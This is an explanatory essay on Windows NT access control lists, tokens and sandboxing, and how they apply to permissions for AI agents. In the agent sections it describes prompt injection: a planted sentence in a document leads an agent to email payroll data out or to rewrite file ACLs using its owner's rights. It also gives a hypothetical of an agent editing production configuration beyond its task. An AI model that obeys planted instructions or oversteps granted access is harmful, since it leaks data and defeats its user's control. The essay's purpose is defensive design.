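# Windows NT access control lists as a model for AI agent permissions, and where delegation breaks it

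## Access lists, agents and the question of whose rights apply

Access control is the part of computer security that governs what people may do on a system once it has established who they are. Windows NT, which Microsoft released in 1993 and from which every current version of Windows descends, handles it with access control lists (ACLs). An ACL is attached to an object, such as a file, a running process or a mailbox, and lists who may do what to it. When a program opens a file, Windows checks the identity the program is running under against the file's ACL and allows or refuses the request.

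An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and makes calls to outside software to carry out a task. Agents need limited rights to the same files that people use, and since 2025 Microsoft has been fitting them into the same access control system. But an agent usually works for someone else, sometimes through other agents and sometimes for several people at once. An access list with entries for Alice and Bob doesn't directly specify which rights apply to a program that works for Alice one minute and Bob the next.

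### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes access control as a table with a row for each party that can act and a column for each object. Each cell lists the party's rights over the object, such as read or write. Lampson called this table an access matrix. Writers have used several words for the parties in the rows; the most useful is "principal", meaning a person, group, program or organisation that can hold rights and to which others can attribute actions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the principal as "the unit of accountability", so the name in the row should also be the name recorded in the log.

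Take an office with two employees. Alice works in Finance and Bob in Engineering, and between them they use three files.

| | payroll.xlsx | design.docx | summary.docx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (Finance) | read, write | read | read, write |
| Bob (Engineering) | no rights | read, write | read, write |

Real systems do not store the table in this form, because a company with ten thousand employees and ten million files would need a hundred billion cells, nearly all of them empty. *Access Control*, by Sandhu and Samarati, describes the usual ways of dividing it. One is to store each column with its object, as an ACL. The ACL on payroll.xlsx has one entry, which gives Alice read and write access. The system refuses whatever the list does not allow, so Bob, who is not on it, has no access. The ACL on design.docx has two entries, one giving Alice read access and one giving Bob read and write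 access.

The system can also store each row with its principal, as a capability list. A capability, in this old sense, is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. Alice would hold three capabilities and Bob two.

Columns and rows contain the same facts, but the system uses them differently when a program requests access. With an ACL, the system has to know who is asking so that it can look up the name. In Lampson's model, the system itself attaches the caller's name to each request, so that no program can pass itself off as another. With a capability, the system doesn't need a name. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a capability to a ticket, and holding the ticket is all the proof the system needs. Many systems combine the two methods. Lampson describes a program that is checked against the list once, when it opens a file, and receives a capability that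 it uses from then on. NT does something similar.

The choice also affects what an administrator can easily find out. Under ACLs, she can see who can read payroll.xlsx by checking that file's list. To find everything Bob can reach, she has to check the list on every object in the system, and she has to do so again to remove all his access. Sandhu and Samarati remark that administrators often just delete the account, which is fine when someone leaves the company but awkward when he only changes department. With capability lists, Bob's rights are all in one place, but she has to check every user's list to find out who can read payroll.xlsx. Engineers built a number of capability systems in the 1970s, without commercial success, and most operating systems since have used ACLs. This is slightly unfortunate for agents, because a cautious owner first wants to know everything an agent can reach,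 and that is laborious to find out under ACLs.

Somebody also has to decide which rights go into the cells. In Lampson's model, one of the possible rights is "owner", and whoever holds it can give others rights to that object. Security engineers call this arrangement discretionary because the owner decides. Its well-known weakness is that it controls who can open a file but not what they do with the contents afterwards. If Alice may read payroll.xlsx and write to summary.docx, she can copy the salaries into the summary, where Bob can read them. Every access involved is permitted, so the company relies on Alice not to do this.

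### Groups, roles and least privilege

Lists of individual names grow long, so most systems also accept an entry for a group, a named collection of users. An entry for Finance on payroll.xlsx would cover Alice and anyone who joins her department later.

A role is harder to define. *Roles Versus Groups* (Sandhu, 1996) reports on a workshop whose participants spent considerable time on how roles differ from groups and left with two definitions of a role. The narrower definition is a named collection of permissions, such as those a payroll clerk needs. The wider one also includes the users who hold the role. Under either definition, someone who looks up a role should easily see what it permits, whereas someone who looks up a group expects to see who is in it. *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, by Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, presents a system in which administrators attach permissions to roles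 and then assign users to those roles. When Alice moves to another job, they change her roles and can leave the permissions attached to each role unchanged.

A person with several roles need not use them all at once. Alice could act as payroll clerk on the days she runs the payroll and as an ordinary employee for the rest of the month. Sandhu and Samarati recommend roles partly because this limits the damage from a mistake, or from an intruder posing as her. It is an application of least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, under which every program and every user should run with the fewest rights needed to do the job. For agents, the important part is that the principle covers programs as well as users, so a program that Alice starts should not automatically get all of her rights.

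### Why Windows NT has a list on every kind of object

David Cutler, who had led development of the VMS operating system at Digital Equipment Corporation, joined Microsoft in October 1988 to build a new operating system. He signed off the first version on July 26, 1993, according to the history *Programming Windows*. Security was in the plan almost from the start. *NT OS/2 Subsystem Design Rationale* (Lucovsky, 1989), an internal paper written when the project still had OS/2 in its name, includes "C2 security features" in the team's mission, along with portability and multiprocessor support.

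To earn the US Department of Defense's C2 rating, a system had to let the owner of a resource decide who could use it, and had to record who did. Custer (1993), in *Inside Windows NT*, gives the commercial motive: government agencies specified security levels when they bought computers, and a system with an approved rating could compete for that business.

NT treats a process or a block of shared memory in the same way as a file, which a rating for discretionary control does not by itself explain. According to Custer, most operating systems of the time handled each type of resource with its own code, and the NT designers wanted to exploit what the types had in common. They turned files, processes, threads, shared memory and about a dozen other things into objects of a common form, and made one component, the object manager, responsible for naming, sharing and protecting them all. A program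 outside the core of the system can reach these objects only through the object manager. Custer likens it to a gate, and claims that it lets anyone checking the system's security find the critical operations in one place. Saltzer and Schroeder had asked for something close to this in their principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object.

Every kind of Windows NT object can have an access control list, but not every individual object necessarily does. Custer notes in a footnote that only objects that more than one process can share must carry the security data that holds the list, so an unnamed object private to one process may not have one. Windows documentation calls the list a discretionary access control list, or DACL. Microsoft's *Security Policy Overview*, written for NT administrators, defines it as the part of an object's security data that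 provides the discretionary protection C2 requires.

This uniformity is the main reason to take NT seriously as a model for agents. An agent may read a file, start a process and change a setting during one task, and NT uses the same kind of access list for all three.

### Agents, tool calls and borrowed rights

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program gives the model descriptions of the available tools, and the model writes a request to use one. This request, called a tool call, consists of a tool name and argument values, such as send_email with an address, a subject and a body. The program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call broadly, as any request from the model that causes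 a system outside it to read, write, compute or send something. The definition includes harmless reads because even a read needs permission. The paper cites a study that found 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

Programs acted for users long before AI agents existed. Lampson observed in 1971 that the reasons for protecting users from one another are just as strong for protecting programs from one another. But operating systems could mostly treat a program as if it were the person who started it. When Alice opens payroll.xlsx in a spreadsheet program, the program runs with her rights, and she has picked the file herself. With an agent, she states a goal, such as preparing the quarterly summary, and the model picks the files. Surapani and colleagues point out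 that the user who asked, the component that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may now all be different parties. An access check that looks at only one name has to use it to represent all four.

When Alice hands over the task, she is delegating, which means that one principal lets another act with some of its rights. Lampson's matrix already contained a simple version of this. Each right in a cell could carry a mark, the copy flag, and a holder of a marked right could copy it into somebody else's row and choose whether the copy carried the mark too. Lampson wanted the flag so that a program could use a right without being able to give it away, which is still a sensible precaution with half-debugged software. The flag controls whether a holder can pass on a right, but not what the right is used for, and Alice presumably wants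 the agent to read the payroll only for the summary.

An agent may also read text planted to make it follow someone other than its user, which is called prompt injection. Somebody could add a sentence to design.docx telling any AI system that opens it to send the payroll to an outside address. Alice would recognise the sentence as out of place, but the model may treat it as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of language models, because whoever planted the sentence gets to use rights that nobody gave them. It is a new form of the confused deputy, an old problem in which someone without the necessary rights gets a program to use its own on their behalf.

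The proposed remedy starts with two separate records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from, and checks both at every tool call. An ACL in Lampson's form pairs principals with rights and has no field for the origin of an instruction.

### Alice, Bob and the office agent

Suppose the company now installs an office agent, a single program that takes requests from either Alice or Bob. It works with the three files and has a send_email tool. The table has no row for the agent and no column for send_email.

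Many requests will cause no trouble. If Bob asks the agent to tidy up summary.docx, for example, both he and Alice could have done it themselves. But suppose Bob asks for the average salary in Finance so that he can put a budget figure in design.docx, and the agent tries to open payroll.xlsx. Alice's row allows this, but Bob's does not. If the agent is running under Alice's account because she started it, an ordinary check will find her name on the list and allow the access. The reverse can also happen. Alice may ask for a correction to design.docx, which Bob can change but she cannot.

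The administrator could add a row for the agent itself. But to do everything that Alice and Bob might each properly ask it to do, the agent would need read and write access to all three files, which is more than either of them has. Sometimes the two will also work on summary.docx together in the same conversation with the agent, so a request won't belong to just one of them.

Surapani and colleagues describe the general problem as "whose authority is exercised, for what task, through which delegation chain". In terms of the matrix, the first, narrower question is whose row the system should consult when the agent opens a file.

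## How Windows NT decides whether a program may open an object

Windows NT uses a record called an access token to determine whose permissions apply to a program. Windows creates a token when a user, Alice, logs on, and the programs she starts normally get a copy of it. When one of them asks to open payroll.xlsx, Windows checks the token and the rights the program has requested against the file's security data. An agent that Alice starts in the ordinary way also gets a copy of her token, so Windows treats its requests as hers.

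### The token, the security descriptor and the access mask

Tokens and access lists identify each user and group by a numeric security identifier, or SID. Forshaw (2023), in *Windows Security Internals*, breaks down the SID for the built-in group Users, S-1-5-32-545. The 1 is a version number that has never changed. The 5 stands for the authority that issued the SID, in this case Windows NT itself. The 32 stands for the set of built-in accounts, and the 545 identifies Users within that set. The SID for Administrators differs only in the last number, which is 544.

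Alice's token holds her own SID, the SIDs of her groups and a SID for the current logon session. It also holds her privileges, which are rights over the whole system, such as setting the clock or making backups. According to Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works*, the check ignores any group that the token marks as disabled, and uses a different token if the program is temporarily impersonating another user.

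Windows keeps a security descriptor for each object. Its main parts are the owner's SID, the DACL and a system access control list (SACL). The SACL contains the auditing rules, which determine when an attempt to use the object is recorded in the Windows security log. The descriptor also has a field for a group, but Forshaw explains that Windows included it for compatibility with the Unix-like POSIX standard and does not use it to control access for Windows applications. Each line of a DACL is an access control entry (ACE), and the basic kind contains a SID, a type (allow or deny) and a set of rights.

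Windows represents a set of rights as a 32-bit access mask, in which each bit stands for one right. For a file, the lowest bit, written 0x1 in hexadecimal, is the right to read the contents, and the next, 0x2, is the right to change them. A program that needs both requests 0x1 + 0x2 = 0x3, which ends in 11 in binary. The low bits have other meanings for other kinds of object. For a process, 0x1 is the right to terminate it.

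Some of the higher bits in the access mask mean the same thing for every kind of object. READ_CONTROL is the right to read the security descriptor, WRITE_DAC is the right to change the DACL, and WRITE_OWNER is the right to change the owner. Govindavajhala and Appel (2006), in *Windows Access Control Demystified*, counted up to 30 different rights on about 15 kinds of object in Windows XP. The check compares bits the same way whatever they stand for, so one routine can serve files, processes and services.

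### The check, step by step

Microsoft's *Access Check Algorithm Pseudocode* gives the whole procedure, including special cases for directory services. The part that matters for an ordinary file can be written in a few lines. In these lines, & keeps only the bits set in both masks, and ~ reverses every bit in a mask.

```
needed = the rights requested

if the object has no DACL: return GRANTED

remove from needed any rights that come from
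    a privilege or from being the owner

for each entry in the DACL, from the top:
    if needed == 0: stop looking
    if entry.sid is not in the token: skip this entry
    if entry is DENY and (needed & entry.mask) != 0:
        return REFUSED
    if entry is ALLOW:
        needed = needed & ~entry.mask

if needed == 0: return GRANTED
otherwise: return REFUSED
```

The variable `needed` starts as the full request, and Windows removes rights from it as it finds entries that allow them. A deny entry applies only to rights still in `needed`, so an entry that denies writing has no effect if an earlier entry has already allowed writing.

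The last line is the default refusal, which Lampson's model also has. If Windows reaches the end of the list without having allowed every requested right, it refuses the whole request. Microsoft's *Access-Checking* describes a second mask in which Windows collects the rights it has allowed so far. Windows clears this mask if the request fails, so the program never receives only some of the rights it asked for.

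A well-known mistake is to confuse a missing DACL with an empty one. An object with no DACL has no access policy, and Microsoft states that any access check on it will succeed. If the DACL is empty, the loop finds no entries and the final line refuses everybody, apart from some rights that the owner always keeps. Forshaw traces the difference to how Windows stores the descriptor. A flag records whether a DACL is present, and a programmer can set the flag without supplying a list. Windows then applies no restrictions, although the programmer may have meant to block all access.

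Suppose the company gives payroll.xlsx a DACL with these three entries, in this order:

1. Deny Contractors 0x2 (write)
2. Allow Finance 0x1 (read)
3. Allow Alice 0x2 (write)

Alice, a member of Finance, opens the file in a program that requests read and write access. A real program would also request a few minor rights, such as reading the file's attributes, which this example omits. The table tracks the last two bits of `needed` for Alice as a regular employee and as a member of Contractors.

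| Entry | Employee asks for 11 | Contractor asks for 11 | Contractor asks for 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny Contractors 10 | does not apply; 11 remains | overlaps on 10; refused | no overlap; 01 remains |
| Allow Finance 01 | 10 remains | not reached | 00 remains |
| Allow Alice 10 | 00 remains | not reached | not reached |
| Result | read and write | nothing | read |

As an employee, Alice gets read access from the Finance entry and write access from her own, since one entry doesn't have to grant both. If she joins Contractors, the first entry denies her write access, and Windows rejects the request before reaching the entry with her name on it. She can't even read the file, although no entry denies her read access, because the program requested both rights at once. If the program requests only read access, the deny entry doesn't apply and the Finance entry grants the request, just as it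 would have before she joined Contractors.

None of the three entries applies to Bob, so Windows skips them all. At the end of the list his request is still 11, so it fails.

A program can request all the access Windows will allow it instead of naming particular rights. Microsoft recommends against this and tells programmers to request only the rights they need. An agent's file tool should follow that advice, both for safety and because a tool that requests write access when it only needs to read will fail on files the user can read but not write.

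When the check succeeds, Windows gives the program a handle that records the granted rights, and does not consult the list again while the handle stays open.

### Why deny entries come first

The order of the entries is part of the policy. If someone moved Alice's own entry to the top of the payroll list, it would remove the write bit from the contractor's request for 11. Only 01 would then be outstanding, so the deny entry would have no effect, and the Finance entry would allow the reading. The same three rules would then let Alice both read and write the file.

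Windows' preferred order, called canonical order, puts deny entries before allow entries. Microsoft's *Why does canonical order for ACEs put deny ACEs ahead* (2007) explains the reason. Swapping two neighbouring entries of the same kind never changes the result, so the only choice is which kind goes first. If all the allow entries went first, the deny entries would have no effect, because the only rights still undecided when Windows reached them would be ones that no entry allowed, and Windows refuses those by default. With the deny entries first, an administrator can grant a right to a large group but deny it to some of its members.

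A deny entry is therefore useful only when another entry would allow the access. Bob doesn't need a deny entry on payroll.xlsx, because leaving him out of the list has the same effect.

The access check does not sort the list's entries. Microsoft's *Order of ACEs in a DACL* warns that the standard functions for adding an entry put it at the end of the list, so the programmer must keep the order right. Microsoft adds that graphical permission editors typically don't show the order. A script that puts entries in the wrong order could therefore produce a list that looks correct in the editor but causes Windows to allow or deny access wrongly.

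### Inheritance from folders

Few people set permissions file by file. An entry on a folder can have flags that make it inheritable, and Windows copies inheritable entries into the DACLs of the files and subfolders inside and marks the copies as inherited. Some entries are only for inheritance, and the access check skips them when a program opens the folder itself. An administrator can also mark a file's DACL as protected so that it inherits nothing.

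According to Microsoft, entries set directly on an object come first in its access control list, followed by those inherited from its parent folder, then those from the grandparent, and so on. Deny entries come before allow entries within each level, but a file's own allow entry comes before a deny entry inherited from its folder.

In the payroll example, suppose the administrator denies Contractors write access on the Payroll folder instead of on the file. The file inherits the deny entry, which now sits below its two allow entries. If Alice joins Contractors and asks for 11, Windows grants the request from the file's own entries before it reaches the inherited one, so she can write. The same deny entry set directly on the file would have stopped her.

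This arrangement makes sense because people usually mean a rule about one file as an exception to the rule for its folder. Microsoft says the purpose of the preferred order is to ensure that a deny entry "actually denies access", but with inheritance, a deny entry overrides only allow entries at the same level or further up. An administrator who wants to keep an agent's account out of a folder therefore can't rely on one deny entry at the top. She also has to check that no file underneath has its own entry allowing the account or a group it belongs to.

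### Groups as roles

Windows comes with groups whose names sound like jobs. Govindavajhala and Appel mention Server Operators, Network Configuration Operators and Power Users. A company can add its own, such as Payroll Clerks, and change its members without editing the access control entries on the payroll files. This saves an administrator much of the work that Ferraiolo and colleagues wanted role-based access control to save.

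A Windows group resembles a role, but an administrator can't easily look up what a group may do, as she should be able to for a role. Windows scatters the permissions of Payroll Clerks across every DACL that lists the group, and stores any privileges the group holds elsewhere.

Alice also can't easily choose which of her groups to use, as she could with roles. On Windows, every program she starts normally gets all her groups, and a program can't switch off ordinary memberships in its own token. The Administrators group is an exception. Since Windows Vista, its members have usually worked without its powers until they approve a prompt, which is much like taking on a role for one job.

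Deny entries also make Windows groups different from roles. In the worked case, Alice lost a right when she joined Contractors. Role-based systems usually contain only permissions, so an additional role can't take a right away. Many of them can also prevent one person from holding two roles that should be separate, such as entering payments and approving them. Windows groups have no such rule built in. An administrator can keep the two groups separate by hand, but the access check doesn't enforce the separation.

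### How people fare with the permissions window

An access matrix shows the outcome for each person and file. The permissions window in Windows XP showed the rules for one user or group at a time, so the administrator had to combine them. CERIAS's *Expandable Grids* gives the example of a user called wesley, who can write to a file because he belongs to a group called ProjectF whose entry allows it, even though his own entry seems to let him only read the file. Many people shown this case in user studies got it wrong.

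Maxion and Reeder (2005), in *Improving User-Interface Dependability Through Mitigation of Human Error*, had already documented such mistakes in Windows XP. People had trouble noticing that two rules conflicted and resolving the conflicts they did notice.

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008), in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, replaced the window with a grid close to Lampson's matrix. Users and groups ran along the top and files down the side, with green squares for access Windows would allow and red squares for access it would refuse. Reeder's team compared the grid with the Windows XP window in a study of 36 people. Endert (2009), in *Visualization*, describes the participants as engineering undergraduates and lists their inexperience as system administrators among the study's weaknesses.

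*Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) presents results for nine kinds of task, each in a small and a large version. In two of the eighteen comparisons, nobody using the Windows window completed the task correctly, against 61% and 89% of those using the grid. In another, 6% of those using the Windows window completed it correctly, against 100% of those using the grid. But the Windows window matched or beat the grid in five comparisons, so participants could use it for some tasks.

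Bauer points out a flaw in the comparison. The grid also used a different rule for conflicts, under which the most recent setting won, so the better scores might have come from the picture or from the rule.

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) tested the interface and the rules separately in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*. They divided 54 students from technical subjects into three groups of 18. One used the ordinary Windows window, another used the grid with the Windows rules, and the third used the grid with a new rule. Under the new rule, an entry for a particular person overrides an entry for a group, and deny wins only when neither entry is clearly more specific. After about ten minutes of training, each participant played a teaching assistant who looked after a music department's file server, with roughly 500 users and groups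 and 500 files and folders.

In one task, participants had to let a user called Jana read and write a handout. She belonged to two groups, one with access and one with a deny entry. Many participants added an allow entry for Jana herself, saw it appear in the window and assumed they had finished. Windows still denied her access because the group's deny entry came first. The display that would have shown this was three mouse clicks away. Under the Windows rules, participants had to either remove the group's deny entry, which could affect its other members, or take Jana out of the group, which could affect her access to other files.

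The Charles task, one of six that tested conflicts, was much like Alice's case. Charles had to join the Alumni group and still be able to read some song lyrics that had deny entries for that group.

| Task | Windows window | Grid, Windows rules | Grid, specific entry wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles: keep a user's access after he joins a group | 0% | 6% | 56% |
| Kent: let a group's deny override a user's access | 78% | 88% | 50% |
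| Lance: deny a user everything in a folder | 0% | 39% | 94% |
| Adria: the reverse of Lance | 39% | 83% | 61% |
| Jana: give access despite a group's deny | 44% | 11% | 89% |
| Pablo: the same problem as Jana | 39% | 22% | 72% |
| All six | 33.3% | 41.7% | 70.4% |

Seeing the true outcome helped a little overall, and changing the rule helped much more. On the Jana and Pablo tasks, people using the grid with the Windows rules did worse than those using the ordinary window. They could click Jana's red square to allow her access, but it stayed red.

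In the Kent task, by contrast, the goal was for a group's deny entry to override permissions that a user already had, which Windows does by default. Reeder and colleagues acknowledge that the better rule depends on the task and that they had no data on how often each kind of task comes up in real offices. Their participants were also novices in a laboratory. Still, two-thirds of the attempts with the ordinary window failed, even though the people making them had just been trained and were concentrating on permissions. Someone who wants an agent to work on a report will probably pay less attention to permissions.

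### Misconfigured services in Windows XP

Professional developers made mistakes too. Govindavajhala and Appel examined a professionally managed network of Windows XP machines with common software from Microsoft, Adobe, AOL and Macromedia. They wrote a scanner that collected access lists from files, services and the registry, the database where Windows and its applications keep their settings. They expressed the access rules, and the ways an attacker might use one right to gain another, as logical statements. A program then searched for chains leading from an ordinary or guest account to full control of the machine. The scan took about five minutes and the reasoning under a second.

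Many of the problems involved services, which are programs that Windows runs in the background. Each service has its own DACL, which can grant the right to change the service's configuration. Microsoft warned developers in its documentation to reserve this right for administrators because the holder can change which program the service runs. It didn't make clear that the holder can also choose the account the service runs under, including Local System, which has complete access to the machine.

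Two of Windows XP's own services gave this right to every user who could log on. The flaw had existed since 2002, and Microsoft issued a patch in August 2004, but the researchers still found it on the network in September 2005. Macromedia's licensing service gave the right to the Everyone group, which includes guests. Adobe's software had 170 program files that Everyone could overwrite, so an attacker could replace one and wait for an administrator to run it.

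The findings about limited accounts are the most relevant to agents. Microsoft had created the Local Service account for system programs that didn't need full access, but the account had permission to reconfigure one of the two faulty services and so could obtain full access. Microsoft described Power Users as a group with many, but not all, of an administrator's powers. The tool found more than 20 routes from Power Users to Local System, so the description was a poor guide to what the group's members could do.

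Windows correctly enforced lists that were wrong, so none of this required a programming error in the usual sense. Govindavajhala and Appel (2007) stress this in *Automatic Configuration Vulnerability Analysis* and call it surprising that major vendors' software routinely had such holes. Their evidence came from one network and one generation of Windows, so it can't show how common the mistakes were elsewhere, and those particular holes are no longer current. In February 2006, the CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Windows privilege escalation vulnerability* (2006) warned administrators about them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Windows local privilege escalation* reported that within days of the Princeton paper's publication, a public exploit citing it had appeared.

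The error in Adobe's 170 lists was dangerous because one person could write to a file that a more powerful person would later run. An administrator who read the lists one at a time might have found the error, but the danger came from the combination. The same combination can arise if an agent may edit a script that an administrator runs every night.

### Privileges, owners and an agent that runs as Alice

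Some users can bypass a DACL. A backup operator, for example, has to copy files that she has no permission to read, so Windows has a backup privilege. A program that has this privilege, enables it and opens a file for backup can read the file whatever the DACL contains. A matching restore privilege allows writing. Neither privilege appears in the DACL of payroll.xlsx, so the DACL does not show everyone who can read or write the file.

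Other privileges take effect at the start of the check. In Microsoft's pseudocode, a user with the take-ownership privilege receives WRITE_OWNER before Windows looks at any entries. She can then make herself the owner, which gives her further rights. Administrators normally have this privilege, which lets them recover a former employee's files.

The owner of an object automatically receives READ_CONTROL and WRITE_DAC. Even if she has no right to read the object's contents, she can rewrite the DACL to give herself that right and then open the object again. Forshaw explains that this rule stops people from locking themselves out of their own resources. *Access Validation*, from the documentation for Windows NT Server, already describes an exception for owners who ask only for these two rights.

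This power is sensible for a person, but an agent that runs with Alice's token gets it too, because the check finds her SID in the token and treats the agent as the owner of her files. If the agent can run commands or scripts, it can open one of those files with WRITE_DAC and add an entry that allows Everyone to read it, without exploiting any flaw in Windows. An agent whose only tool reads files can't do this, because the surrounding program never requests WRITE_DAC, but many agents have a command line.

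Govindavajhala and Appel included this step in their model. They assume that if an attacker has compromised an account that has WRITE_DAC on an object, anybody can gain any right to it. They were thinking of a user who unknowingly runs an attacker's program. An agent that follows an instruction planted in design.docx puts Alice in much the same position, even if no new program reaches her machine. The new entry stays on the file after the agent finishes, so stopping the agent doesn't undo the damage.

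Any program Alice runs has always been able to change her permissions, but a spreadsheet program does so only if its developers wrote code for it. An agent with a command line can change them without such code.

Alice can't solve this with a deny entry. The entry would need a SID, and the only one that fits the agent is her own, so it would deny her access too. The agent could also delete the entry, because it has the owner's rights.

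Windows does offer some firmer limits. In Microsoft's pseudocode, the owner doesn't get her automatic rights if the DACL contains an entry addressed to the owner, which can be written using a special SID called OWNER RIGHTS. This does little for a typical user's own documents, because their DACLs usually give her full control by name, which includes WRITE_DAC. A company can also attach a central access policy to its files. Windows then runs a second check against the company's rules and allows only the rights that pass both checks. The reference to that policy is stored with the auditing rules in the SACL, which an ordinary owner can't edit, so the agent couldn't get around the policy by rewriting the DACL.

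But Windows checks those rules, too, against only Alice's token, so a company policy that stops the agent from writing to payroll.xlsx also stops Alice. Windows can allow her something and refuse it to her agent only if the agent runs under a different token.

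## Giving an agent its own identity on Windows

An agent that runs with Alice's token can do whatever Alice can, including rewriting the access lists on her files. Windows can limit the agent either by starting it with a weakened copy of her token, so that it still counts as Alice but has fewer rights, or by running it under a different account. Both methods are older than AI agents, and Microsoft's current products for agents build on them.

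### Restricted tokens and AppContainer

Windows 2000 introduced the restricted token, which Swift, Hopkins and colleagues (2002) describe in *Improving the Granularity of Access Control for Windows 2000*. A program can copy its own token and weaken the copy in three ways before starting another program. It can remove privileges, such as the one for making backups. It can mark a group as deny-only, so entries allowing the group access no longer count but entries denying it access still do. It can add restricting SIDs, which Windows checks separately.

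The deny-only mark prevents a restricted copy of a token from granting more access than the original. If Alice is a contractor and a program could delete Contractors from a copy of her token, the deny entry on payroll.xlsx would no longer match, and a program using that copy could write to a file that Alice can't.

Restricting SIDs make Windows go through the DACL twice, once with Alice's usual SIDs and once with only the restricting ones. If U stands for the rights the list allows the user and P for the rights it allows the program, the most the program can get is the overlap:

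```
available = U & P
```

Hardly any access list had an entry for a program. If the restricting SIDs appeared on no list, the new program couldn't open the system files it needed to start. A developer had to add entries across the machine or settle for a broad group that was already on most lists.

Windows 8, released in 2012, made the program's half of the check a standard part of the system by adding AppContainer, a sandbox built mainly for apps from Microsoft's store. Each program in an AppContainer has its own SID, called a package SID, which Windows looks for in the second half of the check. Windows also puts entries for a group named ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES on many of its own files, so that these programs can at least start. For broader access, such as to the internet, the token can hold more SIDs, which Microsoft calls capabilities. Despite the name, these are extra identities that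 Windows compares with its rules, not tickets of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder described.

Suppose Alice starts an agent called Reporter in an AppContainer, and the three office files now have entries for Reporter's package SID. As before, the left digit stands for writing and the right digit for reading.

| File | Allowed to Alice | Allowed to Reporter | Reporter running for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
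| payroll.xlsx | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| design.docx | 01 | 11 | 01 |
| summary.docx | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Reporter can't write to payroll.xlsx because the file's entry for Reporter allows only reading, and it can't write to design.docx because Alice can't. If a file has no entry for Reporter or for a group of programs that includes it, Reporter can't open the file, even if Alice owns it.

The two-sided check also stops an agent from changing a file's DACL just because its user owns the file. Alice's ownership gives her WRITE_DAC, but that satisfies only her side of the check. If a planted instruction tells Reporter to open her files to Everyone, the change fails unless an entry also grants Reporter WRITE_DAC.

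### Polaris and the double-click

Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006) built Polaris at HP Labs to protect people from malicious attachments and macros without altering Windows or the applications. It ran each application on Windows XP under its own restricted account.

A separate account has no rights to Alice's documents, so Polaris had to supply the files she wanted to use. When she double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a folder that Excel's account could reach, started Excel under that account and copied any changes back to the original. A malicious macro could damage that spreadsheet but couldn't reach her other documents. Because Excel worked on a copy, Polaris also left the access lists on her originals unchanged.

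Alice didn't have to answer extra security questions because her double-click showed which file she wanted Excel to access. An agent gets no such signal, so someone has to choose its folders in advance or answer a prompt when it requests access to a folder. Microsoft's agent accounts use both methods.

### Agent accounts and the agent workspace

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced separate accounts for agents, which are standard accounts without administrator powers. A user shares files with an agent's account as she would with another person who uses the same computer, and ordinary ACLs enforce her choices. The first agent to use such an account was Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that operates a person's apps by clicking, typing and scrolling.

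The agent works in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, a second Windows session with its own desktop. Alice can keep using the computer, and the agent has a limited view of what she is doing. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for every user of the machine.

In the first preview, switching on the feature gave agents read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Users could withdraw this access only by switching the feature off. By December 2025, Microsoft had added a settings page for each agent with three options: allow always, ask every time and never allow. Each option applies to all six folders, and none gives read-only access, so Alice can't let an agent sort her pictures without also giving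 it access to her Documents folder.

Still, a separate account solves several problems caused by using Alice's token. An administrator can write a deny entry for the agent that doesn't affect Alice. The security log can record the agent's changes under its own account instead of hers. The agent doesn't own her existing files, so it has no automatic right to change their DACLs, although it will normally own any files it creates.

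A new account starts with some access, however. Microsoft notes that agent accounts can use any folder open to all authenticated users, such as the public profile folders. Authenticated Users is a built-in Windows group that covers practically everyone who has logged on with an account, and administrators have long used it to mean "all our staff". If the company keeps old contracts in a folder that this group can read, the agent can read them too, even though nobody has shared the folder with it. The three consent options don't prevent this, because they apply only to the six folders. To keep the agent out, the administrator has to find every such folder.

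AppContainer handles this case better. An entry for Authenticated Users satisfies only the user part of the access check, so a program in an AppContainer still needs its own entry.

A separate account also doesn't enforce Microsoft's principle that an agent must not have more rights than the user who started it. The ordinary access check uses the agent's own token, not the user's. If someone gives the agent's account write access to design.docx so that it can help Bob, the check also lets it write to the file for Alice, even if she can't write to it herself.

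### The process container in MXC

Microsoft previewed a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), on June 2, 2026, and released it for general use on October 7. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presents it as a layer between agents and the kinds of isolation that Windows offers. A developer writes one policy, and MXC translates it into the controls that the chosen kind of isolation uses. The code is open source and also runs on Linux and macOS.

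A policy for Reporter might contain the following, written here in a simplified form:

```
filesystem:
    readonlyPaths:   C:\Office\Payroll
    readwritePaths:  C:\Office\Reports
network:
    allowOutbound:   false
```

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC), uses the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and may need to read the production server's configuration, but it should not change that configuration. Without a limit, it might edit the configuration as the quickest way to finish and break the live site. MXC keeps the policy outside the contained program, so the program can't grant itself more access.

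The developer also decides how much of the agent to contain, from just the code the model writes to the entire agent. In a typical arrangement described in Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a coding agent runs in the user's session while its tool calls and generated code run in containers. The part outside the containers may still have all of Alice's rights. If the developer leaves a built-in file editor outside, the policy does not limit which files that editor can open.

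The default on Windows is the process container, which is based on AppContainer. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) describes how the container works, based on a reading of the June preview's source code. MXC first registers an AppContainer profile under a given name and gets its SID. The same name always produces the same SID, so the container is the same principal from one run to the next. MXC then adds SIDs for any other access the policy allows, such as internet access.

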